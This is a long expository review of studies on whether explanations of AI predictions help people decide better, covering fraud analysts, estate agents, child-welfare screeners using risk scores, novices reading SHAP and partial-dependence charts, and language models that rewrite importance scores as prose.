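Average accuracy can hide over-reliance. Suppose an AI system is right about 80 payments in 100 and an analyst working alone is right about 65. If the analyst starts copying the system, accuracy rises by 15 points, but the analyst no longer catches any of the system's 20 mistakes. An explanation that only persuaded the analyst to copy more would look like an improvement. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that many positive results are ambiguous for this reason. In studies where people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that copying had no advantage, explanations did not improve on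 the AI's prediction alone. When the AI was wrong, people did worse with its help than without it.

More persuasive explanations don't seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 participants who saw only an AI prediction were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations designed to persuade.

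The fraud experiments cannot measure over-reliance directly. A score of 560 doesn't clearly recommend approving or declining, so the researchers could not count how often analysts followed bad advice. In the 2022 figures, the share of fraud the analysts caught fell from 49% with the score to around 40% with real explanations, which is a possible warning sign. But the difference was not significant, and the share was even lower with irrelevant reasons, so the content of the explanations is unlikely to be the cause. Professionals also don't always defer to a model, as some child-welfare screeners overrode scores that were wrong.

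### Results across many experiments

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, are better at detecting small effects. They usually express an effect as a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. If participants' accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.1 is a gap of one percentage point.

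An early meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, included only 11 comparisons between AI predictions with and without explanations. The average effect of the explanations was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, had 7,706 participants for the same comparison and found a statistically significant effect of 0.09. For explanations based on importance scores, it was 0.11. But the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and only 0.05 in those with a low risk, which was not significant and would have been too small for the fraud experiments to detect.

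Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments to see whether people working with AI outperform the better of the two alone. On average they did worse, and explanations made no significant difference. The combination tended to beat both when the people were more accurate than the AI, perhaps because they were also better at judging when to trust it. In one of the experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people reached 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. The fraud analysts may be more like the people identifying birds. According to Martin and colleagues, using the fraud model alone would have lost between 10% and 16% on the payments in the four conditions they compared, while the analysts lost between 9% and 12%, though the intervals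 overlap.

The lack of feedback in most of these experiments may have affected their results. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results and found that only ten included conditions where participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants had explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.31. When they had both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better, by 0.30, although the interval included zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them might be responsible.

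The idea is plausible for fraud work. An analyst who learns that eighteen of the twenty payments with "new shipping address" as a red reason were legitimate can start to discount that reason. The analysts in the 2022 experiment got no feedback while it ran, but they told the researchers that in their normal work they regularly hear about their overall performance and specific mistakes. Explanations might become more useful with such feedback. Testing this would require a longer experiment, and analysts may not learn that they missed a fraud until the cardholder complains.

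### Professionals who did benefit

*Knowing (Not) to Know* (von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that provide the strongest recent evidence of a benefit. In one, 149 German estate agents had to predict the listing prices of four apartments. They could make each prediction themselves or hand it to an AI system whose answer they couldn't see. Half of them first studied SHAP charts showing how features such as living space affect the system's predictions in general, with instructions on how to read the charts.

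| | Without charts | With charts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of own predictions that agents expected to be within 10% of the price | 54% | 44% |
| Share that actually were | 11% | 14% |
| Apartments handed to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error, agents and AI together | €335,000 | €184,000 |

The charts made the agents less overconfident, and the agents handed more of the apartments they would have priced badly to the AI. They did not get significantly better at pricing apartments themselves. The AI alone had an average error of only €114,000, so the agents would have done better still by letting it price every apartment.

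In the other experiment, 200 people who work in finance and insurance predicted whether borrowers had repaid their loans. Those who saw the charts were again less overconfident and delegated more, and the share of correct predictions rose from 63.2% to 66.0%. The charts affected confidence only when the AI's logic differed from the participants' own. For example, a loan officer might be surprised by how much weight the system gives to whether an applicant is a new customer, and begin to doubt their own judgement of new customers.

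These are real gains, and the participants were professionals who needed only a short introduction to the charts. But they learned about their own limits from the charts, rather than about a particular prediction. The researchers withheld the AI's accuracy, and telling the estate agents how accurate it was might have persuaded them to delegate just as much. Since participants never saw the AI's answer before deciding, the experiments also could not show whether the charts would help anyone notice a wrong one. In a working-paper version, von Zahn and colleagues warn that explanations may lower people's confidence even on cases they handle well, which could lead them to delegate decisions they should have kept.

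## Child-welfare screeners and risk scores

Child-welfare screeners decide whether to send an investigator when someone reports possible abuse or neglect. Many reports come from teachers, health workers and police officers. A screener or a small team reads each report and looks up the family's records before deciding. American agencies received 4.3 million such reports in 2018. They investigated 56% and found abuse or neglect in about 17% of those cases (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Sibyl*). If screeners wrongly decide not to investigate, a child may go on suffering or even die, while a needless investigation can cause a family lasting distress.

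In some counties, screeners also see a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from government records. Unlike the fraud analysts, who had largely the same data as their model, screeners have the text of the new report, which the models in this section don't use.

### Five screens for Larimer County

Zytek's team worked for about a year with 19 screeners and supervisors in Larimer County, Colorado, which was introducing a model that uses 461 features to estimate how likely the agency is to remove a child from home within two years. The researchers first watched the staff work in teams without the model. The teams spent five to ten minutes on a case, mostly going through the details and listing "risk factors" and "protective factors", and then took a minute or two to decide.

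Next, three teams each judged seven to nine past cases with the score but no explanation. They tended to disregard the score when it contradicted their own view and had no settled way to resolve a disagreement, though one high score made a team look at the family's history again. One team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it properly, and worried that people might look only at the number and stop thinking critically.

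The researchers then designed five screens, together called Sibyl, and asked the staff about them. They tested four of the screens in two user studies, first with 12 data and social scientists and then with 13 of the county's screeners. Participants read up to seven real reports with the names changed, saw a risk score and the Sibyl screens, and decided whether to investigate. After each case, they said which screens had helped. The scientists completed 75 case analyses, and the screeners completed 73.

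| Screen | Content | Screeners' comments | Helpful to screeners | Helpful to scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-Specific Details | SHAP value of each factor for this child | Similar to their own lists | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Sandbox | New score after changes to the factors | Better for supervisors' reviews | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Factor Distributions | Past children with the same score, and how many the agency removed | Too much to read during a case | 20.5% | 8.0% |
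| Global Factor Importance | Permutation importance for the whole model | Better for training | 0% | 0% |
| Similar Cases | Histories of children with similar data | Could encourage bias | Not tested | Not tested |

Participants clearly preferred the case-specific list, probably because it resembled the screeners' usual lists and was quick to read. It was also the first screen everyone saw, which may have inflated its rating. The percentages reflect what participants found helpful, not whether they made better decisions.

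The scientists said they had relied on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46% of cases, while the screeners said they had done so in 16%. One scientist had no idea what was happening in a case and deferred to the model completely. The screeners could rely on their training instead.

### A newborn who gets credit for not being a toddler

The researchers learned early on to say "factor" instead of "feature", a word screeners didn't use. The term "positive contribution" could also mislead, because to a data scientist it means that a feature raises the score, but to a screener a higher risk is bad. The researchers therefore labelled factors that raised the score "risk", with red bars pointing right, and those that lowered it "protective", with blue bars pointing left.

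The original list included all of the model's factors, many with weights at or near zero. It described yes-or-no columns as true or false, which one participant found hard to interpret, asking for plain statements instead. The final version shows ten factors by default and replaces "child has siblings: False" with "child does not have siblings".

Related columns were more confusing. The model had one column for a child's age in years and others for age groups. Here is how a newborn's age might have appeared, with invented weights:

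| Factor | Value | Weight | Average in the data | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of child | 0 | −0.05 | 8 | +0.40 |
| Child is less than 1 year old | True (1) | +0.60 | 0.10 | +0.54 |
| Child is between 1 and 3 years old | False (0) | +0.30 | 0.20 | −0.06 |

Each contribution is the weight times the gap from the average, so the last row would have a blue bar, implying that not being a toddler lowers a newborn's risk. The arithmetic is correct, but no screener would reason that way. Sibyl's final version combines such columns into one and adds their contributions, which here gives +0.88 for being under age one. The combined row is easier to understand and leaves the total unchanged.

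Better wording can't fix every problem. One screener saw a large blue bar for two parents' missing dates of birth, which the screener said they "can't imagine is protective". The bar may have described the model accurately. Perhaps families with incomplete records have had little contact with the agency, and the model associates a short history with low risk. But "protective" suggests that something keeps the child safe, which a SHAP value can't show. Zytek later helped write the list of properties that make features interpretable, and this feature lacks one of them, a meaningful link with the outcome.

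When asked why they had trusted the model, screeners mentioned its agreement with their intuition in 10 of 41 answers, the largest single category. They mentioned the case-specific list in 21 answers, sometimes only the number of factors in it. When they distrusted the model, they sometimes pointed to a fact it had missed, such as that a case was a matter for the police. They mentioned confusing information in two answers, including discrepancies between the report and the tool. The experiment may have caused these discrepancies by pairing real reports with artificial data.

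Because the data were artificial, there were also no real outcomes to compare the decisions with. Zytek and colleagues left studying the effect on decisions to future work. They saw no sign that screeners used the explanations to correct errors in the model's logic.

### A trial of the score without reasons

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a large trial of a very similar tool in a Colorado county, which tested the score without explanations. The paper doesn't name the county, but it may well be Larimer, given its size, the timing and the tool's designers. The trial began in November 2020, lasted 17 months and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five people could see the score for some families, chosen at random, but not for others. The teams knew what kind of records the score came from and what it predicted, but not why a particular child's score was high or low.

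When teams could see the score, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also lower, and significantly so (*p* = 0.046). Hospital records are a better test than the agency's own decisions because screeners' opinions have little influence on them.

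The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. Among uninvestigated children who scored 20, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and only 0.1 above average with it. The improvement didn't come from obeying the score, because the teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool and didn't investigate high-scoring children more often when they had it.

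The likely explanation is that the model summarised the family's history, while the team had the new report. Teams with the score were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and were also more likely to use words such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together the history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Nearly all of the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes. The number itself may not have been essential, since the researchers can't rule out that seeing any score reminded teams to consider the family's past.

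The teams apparently discussed only the score from 1 to 20, although the screen also showed the probability of removal. Discussing only the score is risky because the probability does not rise evenly with it. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal, while a score of 20 meant 48%.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. One model estimated the risk of removal from home and another the risk of a further report. The tool displayed the highest score that either model gave any child in the family. Screeners saw this score on a red, yellow and green thermometer, as GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the report got a "mandatory" flag, and a screener who didn't want to investigate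 needed a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zero instead of the real values, so a family with a history of reports could look as if it had none. Most scores were still close to correct, but others were several points off. The screeners could always open the correct records in another system.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the scores screeners should have seen up to December 2017 and compared them with the scores displayed.

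| Reports | Share the screeners investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports displayed with a mandatory flag | 66% |
| Reports displayed with a flag by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11 to 15, all others | about 30% |

The screeners overruled 43% of the mistaken flags, compared with 34% of all flags, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. They were even better at catching scores that were too low. Among the reports they investigated with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county provided services in more than half of the cases where the score was too low, but in only 15% of the others. This suggests the extra investigations were justified.

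Two years later, in a more cautious analysis, the same researchers pointed out that the fault didn't affect families at random (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). Families whose scores were too low may have differed from others with the same displayed score in ways that were obvious from the report. A screener who heard about a risk of serious injury could have decided to investigate without suspecting that the score was wrong.

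The evidence on mistaken flags is also thin, because the 2022 analysis included only 41 mistakenly flagged reports. If the earlier figure of 57% came from a similar number, it could easily be 15 points too high or too low. Screeners also seemed more likely to investigate these 41 reports than comparable reports without a flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the paper's strict threshold for significance, but both hint at over-reliance on the flag. Screeners can therefore appear to defer to the flag when these reports are compared with unflagged ones, even though they appear independent when the comparison is with other flagged reports.

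The finding about low scores is stronger and held up in the new analysis. It shows that screeners often didn't follow wrong scores, but not that they knew the scores were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues discuss whether showing screeners the inputs might have helped them detect the fault, which implies that they hadn't detected it.

### Explaining away a score in Douglas County

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed transcripts of team meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, recorded soon after the county introduced a similar tool (*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, 2026). For a random subset of the reports, teams looked at the score after their first discussion. The transcripts show what staff said when they disagreed with a score.

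The workers had received three hours of training, but some admitted that they hadn't read the materials or didn't know which records the model used. The workers knew that the model relied heavily on history, and they often guessed the score before looking. The Douglas model didn't use parents' criminal records, but the workers could see those records and assumed that they raised the score.

Teams didn't question scores that agreed with their decision. They largely ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When a score contradicted their decision, they looked for a reason it might be wrong. Some of the reasons were good. For example, one team thought a score was too high because it reflected accusations against a biological parent with whom the child didn't stay overnight. Other reasons were guesses, such as "probably because of the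 alcohol".

Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association overall between the scores and the decisions. They found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider cuts that might have been signs of abuse. In the other, a score of 20 prompted workers to alert the colleagues already handling the family's case.

The Colorado trial found a benefit even though its model also left out the current report and its teams kept their independence too. The Douglas transcripts can't show whether the teams made the right decisions, so their resistance may have been sensible, stubborn or both.

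### A list of reasons or a second source of facts

When staff in these three counties disagreed with a score, they drew on information from outside the model, such as the caller's account, the correct records or knowledge of who lived with the child. None of them had a list of reasons for the score, so such a list isn't necessary for challenging one. It might still help, but the research on Sibyl hasn't settled that.

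A list could have helped screeners catch the Allegheny fault. Suppose the screen had shown "previous reports: 0" when the file contained six. A screener who compared the two would have found the faulty input and could have told the county that other scores might be wrong too. Without the list, the screener could only disagree with one score at a time. The screener would still have needed the file, because zero previous reports looks reasonable by itself.

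De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this possibility and also its opposite, that screeners might have trusted the neat summary, stopped opening the original records, and so missed more of the scores that were too low. An experiment could test which effect is stronger by giving some teams the score alone and others the score with its inputs, with known errors among the scores.

Staff who aren't given an explanation may also invent one. *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, a page by the technology vendor CAI, reports that Allegheny workers who got little information about the scores developed their own theories of how the model worked, sometimes together. This page is weaker evidence than the field studies, but the Douglas workers' mistake about criminal records shows how such theories can be wrong. A short, accurate list of what the model includes and leaves out might be more useful to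 screeners than SHAP values, because it would show them where their own knowledge adds something.

### Overrides that add error or bias

A screener who rejects a score may be using better information, or may be wrong or prejudiced. The Douglas teams questioned only the scores they disliked, a habit that would lead them to keep a bad decision as readily as a good one. Overrides have increased inequality in other settings. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

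Their own results for Allegheny are more reassuring, though hardly proof that the screeners were fair:

| Who decided | Reports involving Black children that led to an investigation | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 68% | 59% |
| Screeners with the tool | 62% | 53% |
| Simulation: highest scores only | 66% | 51% |

The gap was nine percentage points both before and after the tool arrived. It would have been 15 if the county had investigated the families with the highest displayed scores instead of relying on the screeners' decisions. But the screeners were still more likely to investigate Black children than others with the same score, and the table can't show how much of this difference the facts of the cases justified.

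In the Colorado trial, the score may have corrected a human bias. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, while teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. Some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the size of the change is very uncertain. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every departure from a score reflects expert judgement.

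The measures of a good decision have weaknesses. When Fogliato and colleagues count how many investigations led to services, they rely on the judgement of other staff at the same agency, who may share the screeners' assumptions. They also learn nothing about children who weren't investigated. The hospital data avoid both problems but miss any harm that doesn't bring a child to hospital.

### The tools since then

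Allegheny County later dropped the prediction of further reports from its score and kept only the prediction of removal, according to its human services department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). A high score for further reports could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Under the original design, a family could get a 20 mainly because people were likely to phone about it again, and the thermometer would not have shown whether the score came from that or from the risk of removal. It is less clear whether the county has changed the tool again since 2024.

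In Colorado, the trial county made the score available for all reports once the trial ended in March 2022. The February 2026 version of Grimon and Mills' paper describes similar tools in other counties in Colorado, Pennsylvania and California. Douglas County has also updated its tool. These accounts give no sign that Sibyl's lists of factors have become part of everyday screening.

Many of the Allegheny screeners who resisted wrong scores had learned the job before the tool existed and were used to interpreting the records themselves. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) finds that less experienced screeners' decisions follow the score more closely than those of senior staff who had made such decisions without it. This could mean that new staff defer to the score, or that they have learned to use it better. But staff turnover in child welfare is high, so a county can't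 assume that its next screeners will be as ready to check the records.

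## Novices reading importance charts and plain-language versions of them

The screeners in Larimer County got explanations that researchers had spent a year adapting to their work. People who build their first model on an AutoML platform usually get standard charts and a help page. Studies of how people use such charts variously measure whether they can find a chart, like it, read it correctly, or make better decisions with it, and most of the encouraging results concern the first two.

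### Three charts in DashAI

DashAI is an open-source platform for building models without code. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, tested its explanation screens on ten machine-learning novices and ten experts. In sessions of about an hour, participants trained models on data about customers leaving a company, watched a video on how to read the charts, then produced charts themselves.

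Two of the charts show permutation importance and Kernel SHAP scores. The third shows partial dependence, which is the model's average prediction when one feature has the same value in every row. The software sets the feature to that value, leaves the other columns alone, averages the predictions, and then repeats this for the next value:

$$\text{PD}_j(v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(v,\,x_{i,-j})$$

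Here *f* is the model, *v* is the value given to feature *j*, and $x_{i,-j}$ stands for the other values in row *i*.

The earlier points rule for five borrowers, for example, adds one point per credit card and three for being out of work, and predicts default at six points or more. Two of the five borrowers are out of work.

| Credit cards, same number for everyone | Three borrowers in work | Two borrowers out of work | Partial dependence (share predicted to default) |
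|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | repay | repay | 0% |
| 3 to 5 | repay | default | 40% |
| 6 or more | default | default | 100% |

Unlike permutation importance, the chart shows the direction of the effect, which is that more cards mean more predicted defaults. But a novice could easily conclude that anyone with four cards has a 40% risk, when the rule actually predicts default for everyone with four cards who is out of work and repayment for everyone else with four cards. Some software avoids this problem by drawing a separate line for each case. Partial dependence can also create impossible rows, such as pregnant men, for the same reason that shuffling can.

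DashAI's participants did well on the tasks:

| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Open the explanation screen | 100% |
| Produce and interpret permutation importance | 100% |
| Produce and interpret partial dependence | 90% |
| Produce and interpret Kernel SHAP | 80% |
| Produce and interpret all three together | 90% |

For the chart tasks, however, a participant succeeded if the chart appeared on the screen and they interpreted it aloud. Abarca and colleagues describe no answer key, so a participant who misread the chart, for example by saying that every borrower with four cards had a 40% risk, might still have been counted as successful. The results show that people could operate the screens, but not how many read the charts correctly.

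The samples are also small. Half of the participants did the three single-chart tasks and the other half did the combined one, so 80% for Kernel SHAP presumably means eight people out of ten. Eight out of ten is compatible with a true success rate of about 45% to 97%. The published rates also combine results from novices and experts.

Participants then rated eight statements about the explanations from 1 to 5. The median was 5 for usefulness and for accuracy, and 4 for the other six. The accuracy statement was that the explanations "show me how accurate it is", where "it" is the model. None of the three charts is designed to show how often a model is right, so some participants may have misunderstood them. Alternatively, they may have been thinking of the model's results, which they had opened in a tab earlier in the session.

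Novices tended to be more satisfied than experts, who wanted more detail, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). Abarca and colleagues also conclude that the explanations improved people's confidence in the system. Their design makes this hard to establish, because every participant saw explanations and the paper reports no ratings from beforehand.

### What different users wanted

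XAutoML is a research tool for inspecting the models that AutoML systems produce. Before building it, Zöller, Titov and colleagues (*XAutoML*, 2022) asked 16 data scientists, 11 experts in other fields and 9 AutoML researchers to rank 24 kinds of information by their importance for trusting such a model. Nearly everyone ranked the model's performance first, and surrogate models came next.

The groups differed significantly on only eight of the 24 items, so job titles were a fairly poor guide to what someone wanted. One of the eight differences matters a good deal for importance charts, because the experts in other fields cared more than both other groups about what the columns in the original data meant. This fits the evidence that people prefer explanations built on features they understand. A platform could easily act on it by putting each column's definition next to its bar.

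The same 36 people later tested the finished tool, XAutoML. They first saw the usual AutoML output, a text description of the best model and some error figures, and then explored the same results in XAutoML. They solved 96.2% of the tasks that required looking something up. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement with "I understand what the proposed model does" rose from 3.03 to 4.34, and trust in AutoML models rose from 2.77 to 4.00.

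The look-up tasks had right answers, so they are better evidence than DashAI's success rates. But finding a number on a screen is easier than working out what it implies about a model. The gains in understanding and trust come from participants' own ratings. Everyone saw the plain output first and the new tool second, in an interview with one of the tool's creators, which may have encouraged them to rate it generously.

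People's ratings of their own understanding can be unreliable. Before participants used XAutoML, those who knew least about machine learning tended to claim the most understanding of what the model did. When interviewers asked them about it, they repeated the model's goal, such as predicting strokes, without explaining how it made predictions. They remained convinced that the model would work even when the interviewers challenged them.

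With XAutoML, most of the experts in other fields quickly rejected the model the AutoML system recommended, relying on performance figures and a surrogate model. Zöller and colleagues count this as identifying invalid models, but they don't describe planting any faults, so it is hard to say whether the rejections were right.

In their own illustration, an imaginary doctor called Alice examines several models that predict heart disease. She turns down the best one because it ranks the patient's sex as the second most important feature, and chooses another whose top features make more sense to her. Sex is a well-established risk factor for heart disease, so Alice may have rejected the better model for using sound information.

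The most convincing success came from an AutoML researcher who loaded results from a system that was supposed to try increasingly long sequences of processing steps. Using a time-lapse view, the researcher noticed in under two minutes that the system had suddenly started favouring very short ones, then checked the code and found a bug. However, this researcher already knew exactly what the system should have been doing.

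### Planted errors that data scientists missed

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues planted problems in their study. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a table of 1994 census records, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, a set of charts and a printed tutorial. Five participants got SHAP charts, and the other six got charts of a generalised additive model, which can be drawn directly because it adds up a separate effect for each feature.

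| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by 38 for a tenth of the high earners | 4 |
| Three different names for federal employees | 1 |
| Education recorded in two columns, which split its importance | 3 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Data too old for present-day predictions | 10 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 |

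The marking was generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. The last two problems hardly required reading a chart. One question, for example, asked outright whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today. Participants noticed the other four problems in 11 of 44 possible cases. Yet their average confidence that they understood the charts was 5.6 out of 7.

The false ages made the predictions jump at 38. The chart correctly showed this jump, and one participant took that as a reason to accept it, writing, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

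Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw charts in which the researchers had scrambled the feature names so that the least important features appeared at the top. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they were no less confident in the explanations and rated the model just as ready for use. One of them concluded from scrambled SHAP charts that a college education, a full-time job and a spouse pointed to a high income, "which makes actual sense".

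Across all the conditions, about two thirds of the participants gave the model a favourable rating for deployment.

Survey participants also had to say what the charts' axes represented. Just 5.6% accurately described the score axis for a single prediction, and only 1.9% did so for the global scores. About half showed no understanding of it, and many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true outcomes.

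Writing a definition is demanding, and someone who can't do it may still be able to pick out the third most important feature. Participants who felt surer that they understood the charts tended to answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately. Participants with more machine-learning experience also read the charts better and were less willing to put the model into use. Loan officers have less of that experience, so these results give little reason to expect them to read the charts well. They might, however, be more suspicious than a data scientist of three names for the same employer.

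### The feeling of understanding

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's belief that they understand how something works, such as a bicycle, until they are asked to explain it. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion among people without a technical background who used SHAP explanations, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online.

The participants played the role of private lenders. They studied 16 loan applications in a spreadsheet, each with a predicted risk of default, and the shading of each cell showed how much that value had raised or lowered the prediction. The predictions came from a random forest that used seven features, far fewer than most commercial models use. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding.

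Chromik and colleagues suggest two causes: people turn a few individual explanations into general rules that don't hold for other cases, and Shapley values hide how features interact. The applicant with "+25, +20" shows how both could happen. An officer seeing that explanation may conclude that having that many credit cards always adds 25 points, although on their own the cards added only 15. The officer would feel well informed until asked about an applicant with the same number of cards and a steady job.

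This makes high satisfaction ratings hard to interpret. DashAI's participants rated the explanations without first answering questions with right and wrong answers, and their ratings might have been lower if they had. The illusion could also help explain why the fraud analysts became more confident without making better decisions. A company that trains staff to use importance scores could ask them to predict the model's output for a few new cases before asking them whether the chart is clear.

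### Scores rewritten as prose

A language model could put the scores into words for people who struggle with charts. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, propose an AI agent that would do this for every stage of building a model. The lead author works at JADBio, an AutoML company. The paper describes engineers who hand over a ranked list of features and a partial-dependence chart and think they have explained the model. But the decision-makers want to know how the prediction would change if they did something differently, or whether they can trust the data. Rewriting the scores as prose answers neither question, because the scores don't contain that information.

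Prose might still make the scores easier to follow. Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, built an add-on that sends SHAP scores and charts to one of OpenAI's GPT models, along with descriptions of the columns and the purpose of the predictions. They tried it on a model that detects liver disease from blood tests. Five laypeople and two doctors rated how understandable they found three versions, from 1 to 5:

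| Readers | SHAP chart alone | Chart with generic text | Chart with text adapted to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Doctors | 3.25 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

Laypeople's ratings improved a lot, but from a very low level to just above the neutral point of 3. With only five people, this is a first indication at most. Laypeople rated the adapted text highest, at 3.8, on feeling confident that they understood the model's reasoning. In the lending study, that kind of confidence weakened under examination, and Dwiyanti and colleagues measured only perceived understanding.

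Their paper also reports that in early trials, ChatGPT sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the patient. In the loan example, the same mistake would turn a 50% risk into 5%. The add-on now includes an instruction that defines the symbols for the two predictions.

The other problem, which is harder to spot, is that the language model can add information that is not in the SHAP scores. The sample output says that a patient's high level of GGT, a liver enzyme, may indicate liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". The scores contain nothing about alcohol, and the language model added the remark from its general knowledge. The remark is medically reasonable, but a reader could easily think that the predictive model had found signs of drinking.

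*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) provides better evidence that prose can help. Its system, XAIstories, turns SHAP scores or counterfactual explanations into short narratives. Over 90% of the general audience in its survey found the SHAP narratives convincing. More importantly, in a credit-scoring test, people given narratives answered significantly more comprehension questions correctly than people given only the SHAP values.

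This is a gain in how correctly people read the explanations, which the DashAI and ContextualSHAP ratings can't show, but it doesn't mean they would notice a wrong prediction. A narrative that convinces nine people out of ten helps when the model is right about the applicant but could do harm when it is wrong.

### Whether the prose matches the scores

In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) evaluated the text itself. They gave GPT-4o a list of features with their values and SHAP scores and asked for a short narrative. A company can add a few handwritten examples to show the style it wants, and the software can generate more examples. GPT-4o then grades each narrative using a second prompt. A narrative counts as accurate if its values, scores and directions match the list, even if it omits some features.

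| Examples supplied | Accuracy grade | Match with the desired style (0–4) | Conciseness (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| One handwritten | 82% | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Five handwritten | 78% | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| One handwritten, three generated | 95% | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The language model was most accurate when it wrote long, stiff sentences. Giving it examples made the text shorter and more natural but introduced apparent errors. Generated examples reduced accuracy less, perhaps because the software kept only those with perfect accuracy grades.

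Some of the errors were the grader's own. It had agreed with people on 48 of 50 test narratives, but it later failed a correct one about a poisonous mushroom. It also gave zero for accuracy to every narrative in one set about computer files that might contain malware. Zytek and colleagues suspect that words such as "larger" caused the zeros, because the grader had no information about the usual size of such files.

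The writer had no such information either. It may have assumed that a file was large because the file's size raised the risk. With a loan application, the same kind of guess could lead it to describe an ordinary number of credit cards as unusually high whenever that number counted against the applicant in the model. Giving the writer the average value of each feature would probably prevent this.

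Even an accurate narrative repeats any fault in the scores. If Driverless AI's even split gave age some of the credit that belonged to income, a faithful narrative would describe age as having raised the risk, and the grader would pass it. Ordinary language can also suggest more than a score supports. In one sample narrative, a second floor "adds approximately $16,200 to the price" of a house. The figure matches the SHAP score, but a homeowner might take it as an estimate of how much building another floor would raise the price.

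Zytek and colleagues didn't test the narratives on readers. They suggest using the grader to hide poor narratives and show the usual chart instead, but acknowledge that its mistakes make this risky for important decisions. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) evaluates text from Explingo and XAIstories on further datasets, including one about German loan applicants. Narrativity is roughly how much an explanation reads like a story, which is different from how accurately it reflects the model.

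### Experts who skipped the details

In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026) studied software that recommends the pressure and speed for a machine that crushes ore between two rollers. GPT-5 uses SHAP scores to explain why the recommendation has changed.

Three experts who gave informal feedback found the explanations helpful and accurate, but consistently skipped the detailed breakdowns to look for the recommendation. One, who had no background in SHAP, couldn't follow the section on what the values meant. Darm and colleagues therefore moved a one-sentence summary to the top, removed the raw SHAP values and rounded the numbers, so that 166.8 bar would become 165.

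In their sample text, the software recommends lowering the pressure by 3 bar. Accepting a slightly coarser product lowers it by about 3.5 bar, and coarser incoming ore raises it by about 0.5 bar. This is a good explanation because it uses a unit operators know, the parts add up to the total, and an operator can check both causes against the production target and the ore.

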